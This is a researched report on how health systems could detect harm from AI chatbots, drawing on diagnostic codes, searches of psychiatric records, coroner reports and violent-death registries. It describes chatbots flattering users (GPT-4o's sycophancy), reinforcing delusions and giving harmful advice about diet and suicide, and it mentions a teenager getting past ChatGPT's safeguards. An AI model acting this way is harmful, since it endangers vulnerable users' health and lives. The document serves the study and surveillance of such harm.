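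The WHO accepts proposals for ICD-11 through a public website, and expert committees review them. It publishes a new release every year, but it normally holds changes that would disrupt international statistics for an update every five years. Each country decides when to adopt a release. An American hospital could not use a new ICD-11 code until the United States switched to ICD-11 or copied the code into its own version of ICD-10.

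New codes can be added faster in an emergency. In the summer of 2019, doctors in several US states began admitting young, previously healthy people with severe lung injuries after vaping. The WHO keeps some codes empty for emergencies, and in September it assigned one of them, U07.0, to vaping-related disorders. American hospitals could use the code from 1 April 2020, about eight months after the first alerts. By then the outbreak had largely passed, so the code came too late to help much. CDC had already counted about 2,800 people who were hospitalised or died, using a written case definition and reports from state health departments.

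Vaping injuries were also easier to code than AI-related harm. The lung damage showed up on scans, and doctors treating a damaged lung ask what the patient has been inhaling. One code could therefore cover both the exposure and the illness. AI-related harm includes poisonings, manic episodes and missed tumours, which do not share a single clinical presentation. A combined code for "AI psychosis" would also require psychiatrists to decide whether such a condition exists.

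An exposure code would avoid that argument. ICD-10-CM already has codes for exposure to diethylstilbestrol (DES), a hormone that doctors once gave pregnant women to prevent miscarriage and later found had harmed some of their children. One code covers patients exposed in the womb, and another covers patients with an exposed relative, such as a maternal grandmother. Neither requires the patient to be ill. A similar code for AI could record the exposure and leave the question of cause to researchers. It could also cover a mother harmed through her son's use of a chatbot, as well as the son.

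### Codes that hospitals rarely use

Creating a code does not ensure that coders use it. ICD-10-CM has many codes for social circumstances such as homelessness, hunger and unemployment. CMS and NCHS tell coders to assign these codes whenever the file contains the information, and they relax the usual rules so that coders can rely on notes by a nurse or social worker, or on a patient's own statement if a clinician has signed off on it.

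Hospitals and clinics still rarely use the diagnostic codes for social hardship. CMS found that only about 1.6% of people in traditional Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for those over 65, had one of these codes on any claim in 2019. About one US household in ten had trouble affording enough food that year. The two populations differ, but most hardship clearly went unrecorded.

To code a patient's social circumstances, someone has to ask about them, write down the answer and find time to enter the code, and hospitals earn nothing extra for most of these codes. Homelessness became an exception in October 2023, when Medicare began treating it as a complication that can raise the payment for a hospital stay. Hospitals have no similar incentive to code chatbot use.

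The social codes also show how hard it is to set a threshold. Under the guidelines, living alone does not justify a code unless the file documents a resulting risk or unmet need. A code for chatbot use would need a threshold too. Kahlon and colleagues cite a 2026 Pew survey in which 49% of Americans said they use chatbots, so coding every user would include about half of all patients. If the rule required a documented problem, clinicians would have to judge harm before recording exposure, and analysts would lose the comparison group of users who came to no harm. The broader code is better for surveillance, even though it would seem pointless to the person entering it.

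### Asking the patient

A standard admission question about AI use would address the problem earlier, because coders can only code what someone has written down. Kahlon and colleagues reviewed the literature up to July 2026 and found no validated screening question of this kind and no standard way to document the answer.

Patients are unlikely to mention their AI use unprompted. The same review describes a November 2025 survey of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21, of whom 19% had used a chatbot for mental health advice. Of those users, 63% had told nobody about it. The survey had no question about telling doctors in particular, but users were more likely than non-users to have discussed their mental health with a physician in the previous six months. At least some of those who had told nobody probably had such a discussion without mentioning the chatbot.

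*The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI* (Hudon, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) offers the most developed set of questions so far. AWARE stands for AI use, why, attachment, reality and risk, and effect on functioning. A clinician might ask which tools a patient uses and how often, how it feels to be unable to use them, whether AI has played a role in decisions about medication, and whether it has changed the patient's sleep. The framework also includes a sample note for the patient's file. Hudon, Bhat and colleagues consider "uses ChatGPT" nearly useless as an entry, and suggest recording something like one to two hours of use a day for emotional support and problem solving, followed by any effects on beliefs, treatment and daily life.

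Such a note would be much better than what most files contain, but AWARE is a teaching aid for interviews, and nobody has validated it. Hudon and colleagues say that it is not a screening instrument and do not want clinicians to put every question to every patient. For surveillance, it also matters that none of the sample questions covers when the patient started using AI, because without that date a reviewer cannot tell whether the use came before the illness.

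Kahlon and colleagues want an open conversation that clinicians return to over several visits, starting with a remark that many people now use tools like ChatGPT. This is probably the best way to get honest answers from a nervous patient. To compare hospitals, though, analysts need every hospital to ask the same few questions with fixed answer choices, covering details such as the product, the month when use began and the hours of use per week. A hospital could ask these questions first and leave the rest to the clinician.

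The nurse or doctor admitting a patient would have to add questions about chatbot use to an already long list, and might reasonably skip them for someone with a broken ankle. Timing also matters. The man with bromide poisoning reported no supplements when he arrived and was suspicious of the water that staff offered him, so he might well have wrongly answered "no" if asked about chatbots on the first day. Staff could have asked again before discharge, when he was well enough to explain.

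### A flag in the local record

A hospital can add a checkbox to its own electronic records without the WHO's permission. A doctor who suspected that AI had played a part could tick it, and a reviewer could then read the full file and apply a case definition. This could start within weeks, and the hospital could reword the box as it learned what confused doctors.

A tick box for AI involvement would record a case only if the doctor suspected AI. Busy doctors may forget the box, and some may avoid it because they worry about having to defend the tick in court. Ticks would also rise after news stories about chatbots. Two hospitals with differently worded boxes could not safely combine their counts, and hospitals would not normally send a local flag with the diagnostic codes to an insurer or a national database.

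Even so, a flag combined with a few fixed questions is the most practical of these options for now, and a successful trial would provide the definition that a proposal for a new code currently lacks. The form should offer "not asked" as well as "yes" and "no". Otherwise an empty box could mean either that the patient never uses AI or that nobody asked, and an analyst couldn't tell whether a hospital had no cases or wasn't asking patients about AI.

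## Searching the free text of health records

No diagnostic code refers to chatbots, so a hospital's records will usually mention one only in the free text, the narrative that clinicians write about each patient. A computer can search millions of notes for "ChatGPT" fairly quickly, but someone then has to work out what each mention means. Hospital systems in Denmark and Tennessee have published such searches. Both covered only mental health care, so they could not have found harms such as a tumour that X-ray software missed.

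### The Danish search

The Central Denmark Region provides psychiatric care for about 1.4 million people. In *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use among patients*, Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2025) searched its records for signs that chatbots were harming patients. The search covered all 53,974 people who had contact with the service between 1 September 2022 and 12 June 2025, whose median age was 27. Staff wrote 10,712,856 notes in that time, about 200 per patient.

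The researchers searched for "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", plus ten alternative spellings of each, such as "chat bot" and "Chat GTP". They got the alternatives by asking ChatGPT for likely misspellings. They left out all other product names because ChatGPT dominated the market and they had the impression that Danes had begun to use its name for chatbots in general.

The 22 terms appeared in 181 notes, roughly one in 59,000, about 126 patients. Olsen and Reinecke-Tellefsen independently assessed these notes for chatbot use that "potentially contributes to psychopathology". The examples in their instructions included a chatbot that stimulates a delusion or is the object of one, compulsive checking, an excessive focus on calories, and questions about suicide methods. When they disagreed or had doubts, they talked it through until they reached a consensus. They found potentially harmful use in 38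 patients and used the same process to sort these patients by main symptom.

| Main problem | Patients |
|---|---|
| Delusions | 11 |
| Suicidality or self-harm | 6 |
| Eating disorder | 5 |
| Mania, obsessions or compulsions, depression, anxiety, ADHD-related symptoms, unspecific stress, other | 16 in total, fewer than 5 of each |

The 16 is a subtraction, because the researchers withheld counts below five to protect patients' identities.

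Almost as many patients, 32, used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive for their mental health, such as learning about their illness, talking through problems or easing loneliness. Another 20 used them for practical tasks. If no patient was in more than one group, that leaves 36 with some other mention of a chatbot in their notes.

The test for harm was broad. A patient who asked a chatbot about suicide methods could meet it even if the chatbot refused to answer, and so could a patient with a delusion about a chatbot that had done nothing to encourage it. Few of the 38 would probably rank above "possible" under the graded definition given earlier, because clinicians' notes rarely record what the chatbot wrote. Olsen and colleagues say the notes are not evidence that chatbots caused the harm, because nobody knows how these patients would have fared without one.

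### Why 38 in 53,974 is not an incidence

Dividing 38 by 53,974 gives about 7 per 10,000, but this is not an incidence. An incidence is the number of new cases that arise in a population at risk over a stated period, and neither the numerator nor the denominator here meets that definition.

The 38 cases are only those that a clinician recorded using one of the search terms. Staff did not routinely ask about chatbots, and the search would have missed a nurse's note that used no term more specific than *kunstig intelligens* (Danish for artificial intelligence). The 53,974 people include some who had never used a chatbot, and presumably some whose last clinical contact came before OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

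Chatbot use appears far more often when patients are asked about it than in clinical notes. In *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, Diel, Weber and colleagues (2026) asked new patients at a psychotherapy clinic in Essen, Germany, over six months whether they had consulted a chatbot about their mental health. Of the 812 who answered, 245 (30.1%) had. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* reports even higher shares from surveys of people with a current or past mental health condition, at 38% in the Netherlands and 49% in the United States. In the Danish notes, only 0.23% of patients had any mention of a chatbot for any purpose.

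These groups are not directly comparable, because the Essen patients were all adults and answered after the Danish study period had ended, when more people were using chatbots. But even if only 5% of the Danish patients had used a chatbot, that would be about 2,700 people, and chatbots would appear in the notes of fewer than one in twenty of them. The true rate of harm among users could therefore be far above 7 per 10,000. It could also be lower, if chatbots made no difference to most of the 38.

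The search's positive predictive value is more useful, at about 30% (38 of 126 patients). A hospital repeating the search could expect to review roughly three patients for every one with potentially harmful use. The value depends on the case definition as well as the search terms, and for delusions alone it would be about 9% (11 of 126). It may well fall as chatbots become more common and more notes mention harmless uses, such as recipes and job applications.

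The 30% also applies only to patients. *Ascertaining antidepressant treatment episodes from specialist mental healthcare record text fields*, a study of South London records, distinguishes between mentions, documents and patients, because one document can contain several mentions and one patient can have many documents. Without this distinction, one patient who repeatedly brings up the same problem at weekly appointments could be mistaken for a cluster of cases.

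### The Vanderbilt search

Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center searched their records after noticing a rise in patients with AI-related delusions, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). A June 2026 preprint by Bergson and colleagues, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, covered notes from 1 December 2022 to 1 April 2026. The final version, published in October, extended the search to 15 April.

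Both versions identified the same 73 patients. Chatbot use had worsened psychosis in 28 of them, which the researchers call AI psychosis. Another 17 had neutral chatbot use, and the remaining 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use.

| | Central Denmark | Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|
| Period | September 2022 to June 2025 | December 2022 to April 2026 |
| Patients | 53,974 | 215,712 |
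| Search terms | "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and misspellings | AI-related words, including "AI" |
| Who could count as a case | Any psychiatric patient | Patients diagnosed with a psychotic disorder |
| Cases | 38, including 11 with mainly delusions | 28 |
| Cases per 10,000 patients | 7.0 (2.0 for delusions) | 1.3 |

The Danish figure is about five times as high, but most of the gap disappears when the comparison is limited to delusions. The rates are then 2.0 and 1.3 per 10,000, which are surprisingly close given the different countries, search terms and raters. Neither rate is an incidence, since clinicians in both places could have left most cases out of their notes.

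Of the 28 patients with AI psychosis, 17 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 neutral users and 8 of the 28 patients who only had delusions about AI. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people early in a psychotic illness may be particularly vulnerable. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that these patients are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them.

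Differences in note-taking could explain part of the result. A first episode usually leads to a long assessment, in which staff ask what has changed in the patient's life and often speak to relatives. Someone who has had schizophrenia for ten years may get a short follow-up note that could easily leave out harmful chatbot use. Asking every patient the same questions would show how much of the difference is real.

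The timing of the cases is also suggestive but hard to interpret. Clinicians documented 24 of the 28 cases after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). About 57% of the study period fell after that release, so if the cases had been spread evenly, 16 would have come after it. However, far more people were using chatbots by then, and clinicians had heard more about the risks. The later period also includes GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's standard model in August 2025, and some patients may have used other companies' products. Bergson and colleagues acknowledge that their study design cannot establish cause.

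They are less cautious about their overall figure of 0.013%, which they say converges with OpenAI's estimates that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The estimate for users is five times as high as theirs, the other is a share of messages, and neither measures harm. Their own figure counts patients over more than three years, so any resemblance is probably a coincidence.

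### From keyword to case

In both studies, a computer found the words and people judged what they meant. Simple methods are still common. *Natural Language Processing Applied to Psychiatric Clinical Notes*, by Rao, Chen and colleagues, reviews 101 studies published between 2021 and 2025 that used software to analyse English-language psychiatric notes. Of these, 36 relied on hand-written rules and 34 combined approaches, typically rules with machine learning. Only six used large language models.

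A search starts with a list of words, and short words cause the most trouble. Doctors also use "AI" to abbreviate aortic insufficiency, a leaking heart valve, and a search for those two letters that isn't limited to whole words would match "pain" and "daily". "Claude" is also a person's name. The list should include misspellings, because clinicians type quickly or dictate. A hospital could find these by pulling out every word in its own notes that begins with "chat", rather than asking a chatbot to guess them.

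Next, the software has to work out from the words around each match whether the statement is affirmed or denied, whether it concerns the present or the past, and whether it is about the patient or somebody else. In the sample note that Hudon and colleagues recommend to clinicians, an imaginary patient "denies using AI for support related to suicidal or self-harm thoughts". A program that looked for "AI" near "suicidal" would flag this patient despite the denial. A simple rule can discard any match that closely follows "denies" or "no", but it would also discard "denies that ChatGPT is only a computer program", which may be the most important evidence in the file.

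A language model can handle sentences like these better because it takes the whole passage into account. Nobody appears to have published such a search for chatbot harm, but *Detecting Pediatric Emergency Service Use for Suicide and Self-Harm* (Edgcomb, 2026) shows how one might work. The study covered 28,861 notes from 3,828 emergency visits by children and teenagers in California. Two trained staff members labelled whether each visit was related to suicide or self-harm, and two child psychiatrists reviewed any disagreements. The researchers used 724 of the visits to develop instructions for the language model. The model then scored each note from the remaining visits on a scale from −3 (definitely no suicidal thoughts or self-harm) to +3 (definitely some), and each visit received the highest score among its notes.

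Edgcomb measured accuracy as the probability that a randomly chosen true case would score higher than a randomly chosen non-case, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Diagnostic codes and the main complaint reached 0.865. Adding all the other structured data, such as screening results and medication, raised this to 0.965, and adding the language model's scores raised it to 0.977. The text added only a little because the structured record was already detailed. Hospitals have no structured data on chatbots, so detection would depend almost entirely on the text.

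In the last step, at least two people should independently check each flagged record against a written case definition, and a third can settle disagreements, as at Vanderbilt. Reviewers need the surrounding notes as well as the flagged sentence, because a patient's remark such as "ChatGPT says that I have bipolar disorder", an example from Kahlon and colleagues, could come from someone who is manic or from someone who has correctly recognised their own illness.

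### False alarms in ten million notes

A language model could read every note, without a keyword search. It might find cases that no word list would catch, such as a note that a man stopped his tablets because "his friend on the computer" told him to. This is difficult because almost none of the notes have anything to do with chatbots, whereas 46% of visits in Edgcomb's study were true cases.

A model that screened all 10,712,856 Danish notes with a specificity of 99.9% would still raise about 10,700 false alarms. If 200 notes described harm from a chatbot and the model found every one, fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct. One person spending two minutes on each flagged note would need about nine working weeks to read them all.

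| Specificity | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 535,600 | 0.04% |
| 99% | 107,100 | 0.2% |
| 99.9% | 10,700 | 1.8% |
| 99.99% | 1,070 | 16% |
| 99.999% | 107 | 65% |

The first row is realistic. epocrates, a medical information service, describes a language model that searched public chatbot conversations for mental health content. Checked against 370 conversations that people had coded by hand, the model had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 95%. Its positive predictive value was as high as 67% only because such content was fairly common, at roughly one conversation in ten if those figures apply throughout. The same specificity would produce more than half a million false alarms in the Danish archive.

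Hospitals would also struggle to prove that a model was accurate enough. If a model makes no mistakes on 1,000 irrelevant notes, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 1,000. (By the rule of three, the upper 95% confidence limit for the error rate after *n* trials without an error is about 3/*n*.) To demonstrate a specificity of 99.99%, a hospital would have to test the model on about 30,000 irrelevant notes without a mistake, which is slightly more than all the notes in Edgcomb's study.

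Keyword searches mostly avoid this problem because the words are so rare. Even if all 181 Danish matches had been irrelevant, the search would have had a specificity of 99.998%. The practical solution is to search with a broad word list first, then give the model only the notes that match. Suppose the list finds 5,000 notes, including 180 of the 200 that describe harm. A model with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would flag 162 of those and 241 others. Two people could read these 403 notes in a couple of days, and 40% of the notes would describe harm. The process would miss 38 relevant notes, 20 because they contained none of the words and 18 because the model rejected them.

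### What ends up in the notes

Even better software cannot find what clinicians did not write down, and what they write down changes over time. The number of Danish notes mentioning chatbots rose over the study period. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard attributes part of the rise to growing awareness among staff, though he also believes the study found only "the tip of the iceberg". At Vanderbilt, clinicians had noticed the problem before anyone searched the records, so some of them were probably already asking about it.

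Counting harmless mentions of AI can help to distinguish a rise in harm from a rise in staff awareness. If staff are just asking about AI more often, notes about using it for recipes and homework should increase along with notes about delusions. A rise in mentions of harm alone would be more worrying but still not conclusive, because a doctor who has read about AI psychosis may ask only the patients who seem psychotic.

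Product names also change. Google renamed its Bard chatbot Gemini in 2024, so a word list from 2023 would have missed later mentions under the new name, and a list updated to include "Gemini" would also match mentions of the star sign. ChatGPT was the documented product in only 15 of Vanderbilt's 28 AI psychosis cases, so a search for that name alone could have missed the other 13.

Many clinicians now use an ambient scribe, AI software that listens to the appointment and drafts the note. *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (2026) compared 20,302 notes from two Massachusetts hospital systems and found that AI-drafted notes recorded more psychiatric symptoms than notes by human scribes or by doctors working alone. Yet doctors who used the software were less likely than colleagues without a scribe to respond with a referral, a new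 diagnosis or an antidepressant. Recorded symptoms could therefore rise after a hospital introduces AI scribes, even if its patients are no sicker. But the software might also record a passing remark about ChatGPT that a busy doctor would have left out.

Scribes make mistakes as well. Yazdany, who directs AI monitoring at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), describes a patient who had serious side effects from tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system. The patient and her doctor decided to stop the drug, but the scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus". A scribe could similarly record that a patient still uses ChatGPT after they have stopped, and a reviewer who had only the note could not detect the error.

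Even a note that does mention ChatGPT may not refer to the patient's use of it. *New EHR Connection Allows Clinicians to Query Patient Charts Through ChatGPT* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI introduced a connection that lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's chart through ChatGPT for Healthcare. If doctors begin to write "chart reviewed with ChatGPT", a search will need to exclude that phrase, or it could match thousands of notes about people who have never used a chatbot.

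Both studies also covered only people already in mental health care. The Danish data would not have included people who saw only a family doctor or no clinician, or the man with bromide poisoning if only a general hospital had treated him. Vanderbilt's search also required a psychotic disorder, so it would have excluded most patients like the 11 in Denmark whose main problem was suicidality, self-harm or an eating disorder.

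Researchers plan a third search in South London, where they can use de-identified records from a mental health trust that serves about 1.36 million people. Morrin, in *Use of artificial intelligence chatbots among South London and Maudsley service users*, proposes to count mentions of chatbots, find out which patients use them and how, and review a set of records from people with psychosis. No results appear to be out yet. *The association between older adult abuse and emergency department attendance* describes two features of the record system that would help this work. Researchers have already linked it to national hospital data, so they could follow patients beyond psychiatric care. They also publish their text-search programs in an open catalogue with performance figures for each one, which would let another hospital judge a chatbot search before copying it.

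## Coroner reports and death registries

When someone dies suddenly or violently, police may read the chatbot conversations on their phone, including any they never mentioned to a clinician. Police do this on behalf of a coroner, the official who investigates unnatural and unexplained deaths. In many American states, medical examiners have this role. In England and Wales, the investigation often ends in a public hearing called an inquest.

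### What a death investigation can find

Clinicians learn about AI use mainly from the patient, but death investigators can search devices, read messages to friends and question relatives. Much of this evidence has dates, which can show whether chatbot use began before or after the person's decline.

In some deaths, nearly all the evidence is on a phone. Particle News' *Coroner Leaves Cause Unresolved in Bolton Woman's Death* describes a 23-year-old whose death went unnoticed for about a year. Police knew of no contacts after her last recorded messages, on 30 July 2024, which asked ChatGPT for help. No hospital could have recorded these messages, but they do not show that ChatGPT harmed her. The pathologist could not determine a cause of death, detectives found no clear sign that she had meant to die, and the coroner recorded an open conclusion. Her case is an AI mention with documented use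 and no established link to her death.

Coroners can also demand evidence by law. Government Events' *What can be learnt from coroners' inquests and 'Prevention of Future Deaths'* outlines a procedure, available since April 2024, for investigating children's deaths. The coroner notifies Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, which must order an online platform to hand over information about what the child saw, posted and shared. Since September 2025, Ofcom has also had to order the platform to preserve it. The procedure rests on the Online Safety Act, which may not cover every chatbot. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a minister said that the Act covers AI services that search the live web or let users share content with one another. A companion app that does neither might fall outside it.

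Even a platform within the law's scope may not supply records. In *Leo Barber*, Gritt (2025), an assistant coroner in London, reported on a 16-year-old who died by suicide in November 2023. Gritt found that a suicide discussion forum had probably reinforced the boy's decision. He used the Ofcom procedure to seek Google's records of the boy's online activity and received nothing. As Gritt understood Google's position, its American company held the data and US law prohibited it from complying. Police could investigate the boy's activity only because his parents could provide his likely usernames and passwords. OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI are also American companies, so a coroner seeking their chat logs might meet the same objection.

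### What the death certificate leaves out

Very little of this detail reaches the death certificate, which mainly records the medical cause. In the forum case, Gritt gave the medical cause as physical injuries and his conclusion as "suicide". He noted the forum's contribution separately, on the form that records the inquest's findings, so anyone with only the cause and the conclusion would not know that the boy had visited a forum.

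Statistical offices convert the certified cause of death into the same kind of ICD codes that hospitals use. American death certificates also have a line for how an injury occurred, where a medical examiner could write "followed advice from a chatbot". No code exists for that detail, so it would be missing from the national figures and a researcher would need the original text.

Coroners can also reach different conclusions about deaths that similarly involve a chatbot. To conclude that a death was suicide, a coroner must find it more likely than not that the person acted deliberately and intended to die. If someone died after following a chatbot's bad advice about diet or medicines, the coroner would more likely conclude that the death was an accident or misadventure. A search limited to suicides would miss that death, even if the chatbot's role was much clearer than in the suicides it found.

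### Reports to prevent future deaths

Coroners in England and Wales write Prevention of Future Deaths (PFD) reports, which are usually public and can be addressed to a company. These reports are the official records most likely to show an AI product's role in a death, because a coroner can describe the product in ordinary prose and require its maker to respond.

A law passed in 2009 made these reports, previously optional, a duty for coroners. The Chief Coroner's guidance chapter *Reports to prevent future deaths (PFDs)* requires a report when something in the investigation raises a concern that other people could die and the coroner believes that somebody should act to reduce the risk. The guidance calls the threshold for concern "relatively low". The problem need not have caused the death under investigation, or even be likely to cause a similar one. After the Grenfell Tower fire in London,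 for example, a coroner's report raised the survivors' need for mental health support.

A coroner who finds dangerous answers in a dead person's chat history can send the company a Prevention of Future Deaths (PFD) report without deciding whether those answers caused the death. PFD reports are therefore more useful for detecting signals than for counting cases. Reviewers would still have to apply a case definition to each report, and many would probably be classed as "possible" at most.

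The recipient has 56 days to reply. It must either describe what it has done or will do, with a timetable, or explain why it proposes no action. The coroner may not prescribe a remedy and has no power to follow up on a missing or vague reply, although the judiciary may publish the names of those who fail to respond. Of 586 mental health cases in reports published up to June 2025, 22% had no reply online.

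Under the guidance, two coroners could reasonably reach opposite opinions on the same facts about whether action is needed. Coroners also have no duty to look for evidence on wider matters that might justify a report. Community Living's *Reducing risks of further deaths* puts the number of reports at about one for every 100 inquests. The rate might be higher for deaths involving chatbots, because chatbots are a new and much-discussed hazard, but nobody has measured it.

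### The Walker inquest and the missing report

The inquest into the death of Luca Cella Walker, a 16-year-old from Hampshire, directly concerned ChatGPT. OECD's *Teenager Dies by Suicide After ChatGPT Provides Harmful Advice* (2026) describes how he asked the chatbot about suicide and got past its safeguards. The page is from an AI incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an intergovernmental body.

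The page also states that ChatGPT's failure "directly contributed to his death". The OECD labels this summary as AI-generated, and the summary does not attribute the judgement to the coroner, so recording it as an official finding would be a mistake. The entry helps locate the case, but the evidence for grading it would have to come from the inquest, above all from the conversations and their dates.

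No Prevention of Future Deaths report appears to have named an AI chatbot so far, so there seem to be no company replies to examine. This is only weak evidence that coroners have no concerns about chatbots.

One reason is that a company can remove the grounds for a report before the inquest ends. The Chief Coroner advises that a report is unnecessary if the likely recipient has already dealt with the risk, and AI companies update their products often. If a chatbot gave a dangerous answer and its maker fixed the fault before the inquest the following year, the coroner could reasonably decide not to write a report. That makes sense for prevention, but it removes the public record that surveillance would depend on. The coroner could still write a report if they doubted that the fix worked or thought that other companies' chatbots had the same fault.

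Redaction could also hide a product's name. Under the Chief Coroner's *PFD Publication Policy 2026* (2026), officials usually remove information on how a death can be caused, and the guidance for coroners lists websites used to plan a death among the details to remove. It is unclear whether officials would treat a chatbot as such a website. In Gritt's published report, the word "redacted" replaces the forum's name throughout, but Google's name remains because the report was addressed to it. Searching the recipients for "OpenAI" as well as the text for "ChatGPT" would reduce the risk of missing a report. A researcher can also ask the local coroner for the original.

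Coroner reports also take a long time to appear. Gritt's inquest ended almost 22 months after the boy's death, and Google's reply was due in December 2025, just over two years after the death. Coroners may report earlier if a matter is urgent, but they usually wait until they have heard all the evidence. According to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Reports to Prevent Future Deaths (PFD reports)*, they then send the report and any replies for publication together, after the deadline for replies. By then, the company may have retired the model involved in the death.

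### Finding a pattern across reports

A single PFD report can draw attention to a hazard, and several can show that it is recurring. Molly Rose Foundation's *Missed chances, lost lives* (2025) lists 40 reports in which coroners had raised concerns about suicide forums, a particular substance or both. The foundation, a British suicide prevention charity, used them to argue for tighter regulation. Coroners could write a similar series of reports about chatbots, but someone outside the courts would have to assemble it. The Chief Coroner stopped sorting reports into categories in April 2026, on the grounds that coroners' role was not "to carry out thematic or policy analysis".

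The categories had been unreliable anyway. Georgia Richards, whose team built a searchable database of the reports, found that only about one in five suicides was catalogued under "suicide". Researchers who relied on that label would have missed most of the suicide reports, and the ones they found might not have been typical. Users of the judiciary's website can now search the full text instead, which suits a subject like AI that never had its own category.

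A language model can also find relevant reports that a word search would miss. Osian, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Thematic Review of Prevention of Future Deaths Reports*, tested this with PFD Toolkit, a free program that downloads the reports, converts scanned pages to text and passes them to a model. They tried to repeat an Office for National Statistics study in which staff had manually identified 37 reports on suicides by people aged 18 or under, published between January 2015 and November 2023. The toolkit found 62 in the same period, plus 10 from earlier years. It took 8 minutes and 16 seconds to screen 4,249 reports and sort the coroners' concerns into themes.

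The ONS had not released its list, so nobody could check whether the toolkit's 62 reports included all of the original 37. Osian and colleagues instead asked three clinicians to classify 144 reports, half of which the toolkit had flagged. The toolkit agreed with the clinicians' final decisions on 91% of them. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.82.

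These results are good, but they do not show how many relevant reports the toolkit missed. It rejected 4,177 reports, and the clinicians checked 72 of them. If the 72 were a random sample, each missed case among them would correspond to about 58 among all the rejected reports. Osian and colleagues give only the overall agreement, without separating missed cases from false alarms. Only a few reports among thousands may involve chatbots, so missing two or three could hide the pattern. A search for chatbots should therefore allow many false alarms, since a person could read a few dozen doubtful reports in a day or two.

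The toolkit also cannot recover facts that a coroner left out. Coroners do not have to give the dead person's age or list the apps on their phone. Only 4 of the 72 child suicide reports raised concerns about internet content and controls, while 41 raised concerns about inadequate procedures or failures to follow them. Most of those reports predate the widespread use of chatbots, but the figures suggest that coroners have written much more about failings in services than about what children encountered online.

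### The American registry of violent deaths

The United States has no national equivalent of the PFD report. The CDC's National Violent Death Reporting System (NVDRS) covers far more deaths than PFD reports do and describes them in a standard format, but no company has to respond to anything in it.

The system covers suicides, homicides, deaths of undetermined intent and a few other kinds of death, such as accidental shootings. In each state, trained staff called abstractors collect the death certificate, the coroner's or medical examiner's report and the police report. They fill in several hundred fields, including circumstances such as a recent argument, a job problem or a history of mental illness. They also write two short narratives, one based on the coroner's or medical examiner's report and the other on the police report.

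| | PFD reports | NVDRS |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths covered | Any kind, if the coroner sees a continuing risk | Mainly suicides and homicides |
| Yearly volume | Several hundred reports | Tens of thousands of deaths |
| Author of the text | The coroner | An abstractor summarising other people's files |
| Duty to reply | Within 56 days | None |
| Access to the text | Public, with redactions | Researchers have to apply |

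No standard field appears to record chatbot use, so researchers would again have to search the text. Chatbot use appears in the text only if an investigator noticed it and reported it, and an abstractor then chose to include it in a summary of limited length. The registry would normally exclude an accidental poisoning that resulted from a chatbot's advice.

Language models have already extracted information from these narratives that the fields do not contain. Researchers have used them to study the online activity of young people who died by suicide, which is the closest existing work to a search for mentions of chatbots. Ranjit and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Intervention Opportunities for Suicide Prevention with Language Model Assistants*, compared a model's answers with the abstractors' entries in 50 fields and found that they matched about 85% of the time. Experts reviewed disagreements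 and found that 38% exposed inconsistencies in the original entries. The model was therefore useful for checking the registry, but its corrections still needed review because most of the disagreements did not reveal such inconsistencies.

Ranjit and colleagues also created a new variable for contact with lawyers, which no existing field captured. An expert drafted a definition, the model applied it, and the expert revised it after reviewing the model's mistakes. This worked about as well as a slower manual process. The same method could create a variable for chatbot use, and because the narratives already exist, researchers could apply a definition written today to deaths from late 2022 onwards. Nobody appears to have published such a search.

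CDC usually releases a year's data about two years later, after the states have gathered and checked their files. A search at the end of 2026 would therefore probably reveal little about deaths in 2025 or 2026, when chatbot use was much more common than in earlier years.

### Phones that nobody reads

All these records depend on someone examining the right device. Police may be unable to unlock a phone, or the person who died may have deleted the conversations. If the cause of death seems obvious, investigators have little reason to read months of chat history, particularly when a relative has described a divorce or a long depression.

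Investigators probably look harder in some cases than in others. A teenager's parents may know the password and insist that police check the phone, whereas an older man who lived alone may have nobody to ask on his behalf. *Not discussed* (Mezuk et al., 2021) found that the presence and length of NVDRS narratives also varied with characteristics including race and age. If investigators or abstractors write less about one group, a search will find fewer chatbot cases in that group even when the harm is equally common. Researchers could partly correct for this by comparing narratives of similar length, but that would not account for evidence missed because a phone stayed locked.

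Publicity can inflate these counts, as it can inflate counts from clinicians' notes. It would help if investigators recorded whether they had examined the person's AI use. Analysts could then calculate the share of examined cases that involved a chatbot, which would be less sensitive to changes in how often investigators checked.

Deaths are also only a small part of the harm. Most people survive a suicidal crisis, and a psychotic episode can end someone's job or marriage without endangering their life. The man with bromide poisoning, the London man who refused olanzapine and the Californian woman who relapsed all survived, so no coroner had reason to investigate their cases.

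## Poison centres and voluntary registries

Someone who survives a chatbot's bad advice can tell others about it, and if the advice involved something poisonous, they may phone a poison centre within minutes. The United States has 55 poison centres, which offer free help by phone at any hour. Public health officials have long used records of these calls to identify dangerous products, and the same approach could work for some kinds of harm from AI.

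### From a phone call to a national database

Suppose a father calls because his two-year-old has bitten into a laundry detergent pod. A specialist asks what happened, how much the child swallowed and how she is now, then tells him what to do. The specialist also codes the product, records the reason (here "unintentional") and follows up to learn the outcome. In Kansas, according to the *2016 Annual Report of the University of Kansas Health System Poison Control*, ten nurses and pharmacists did this work, with medical toxicologists on call around the clock.

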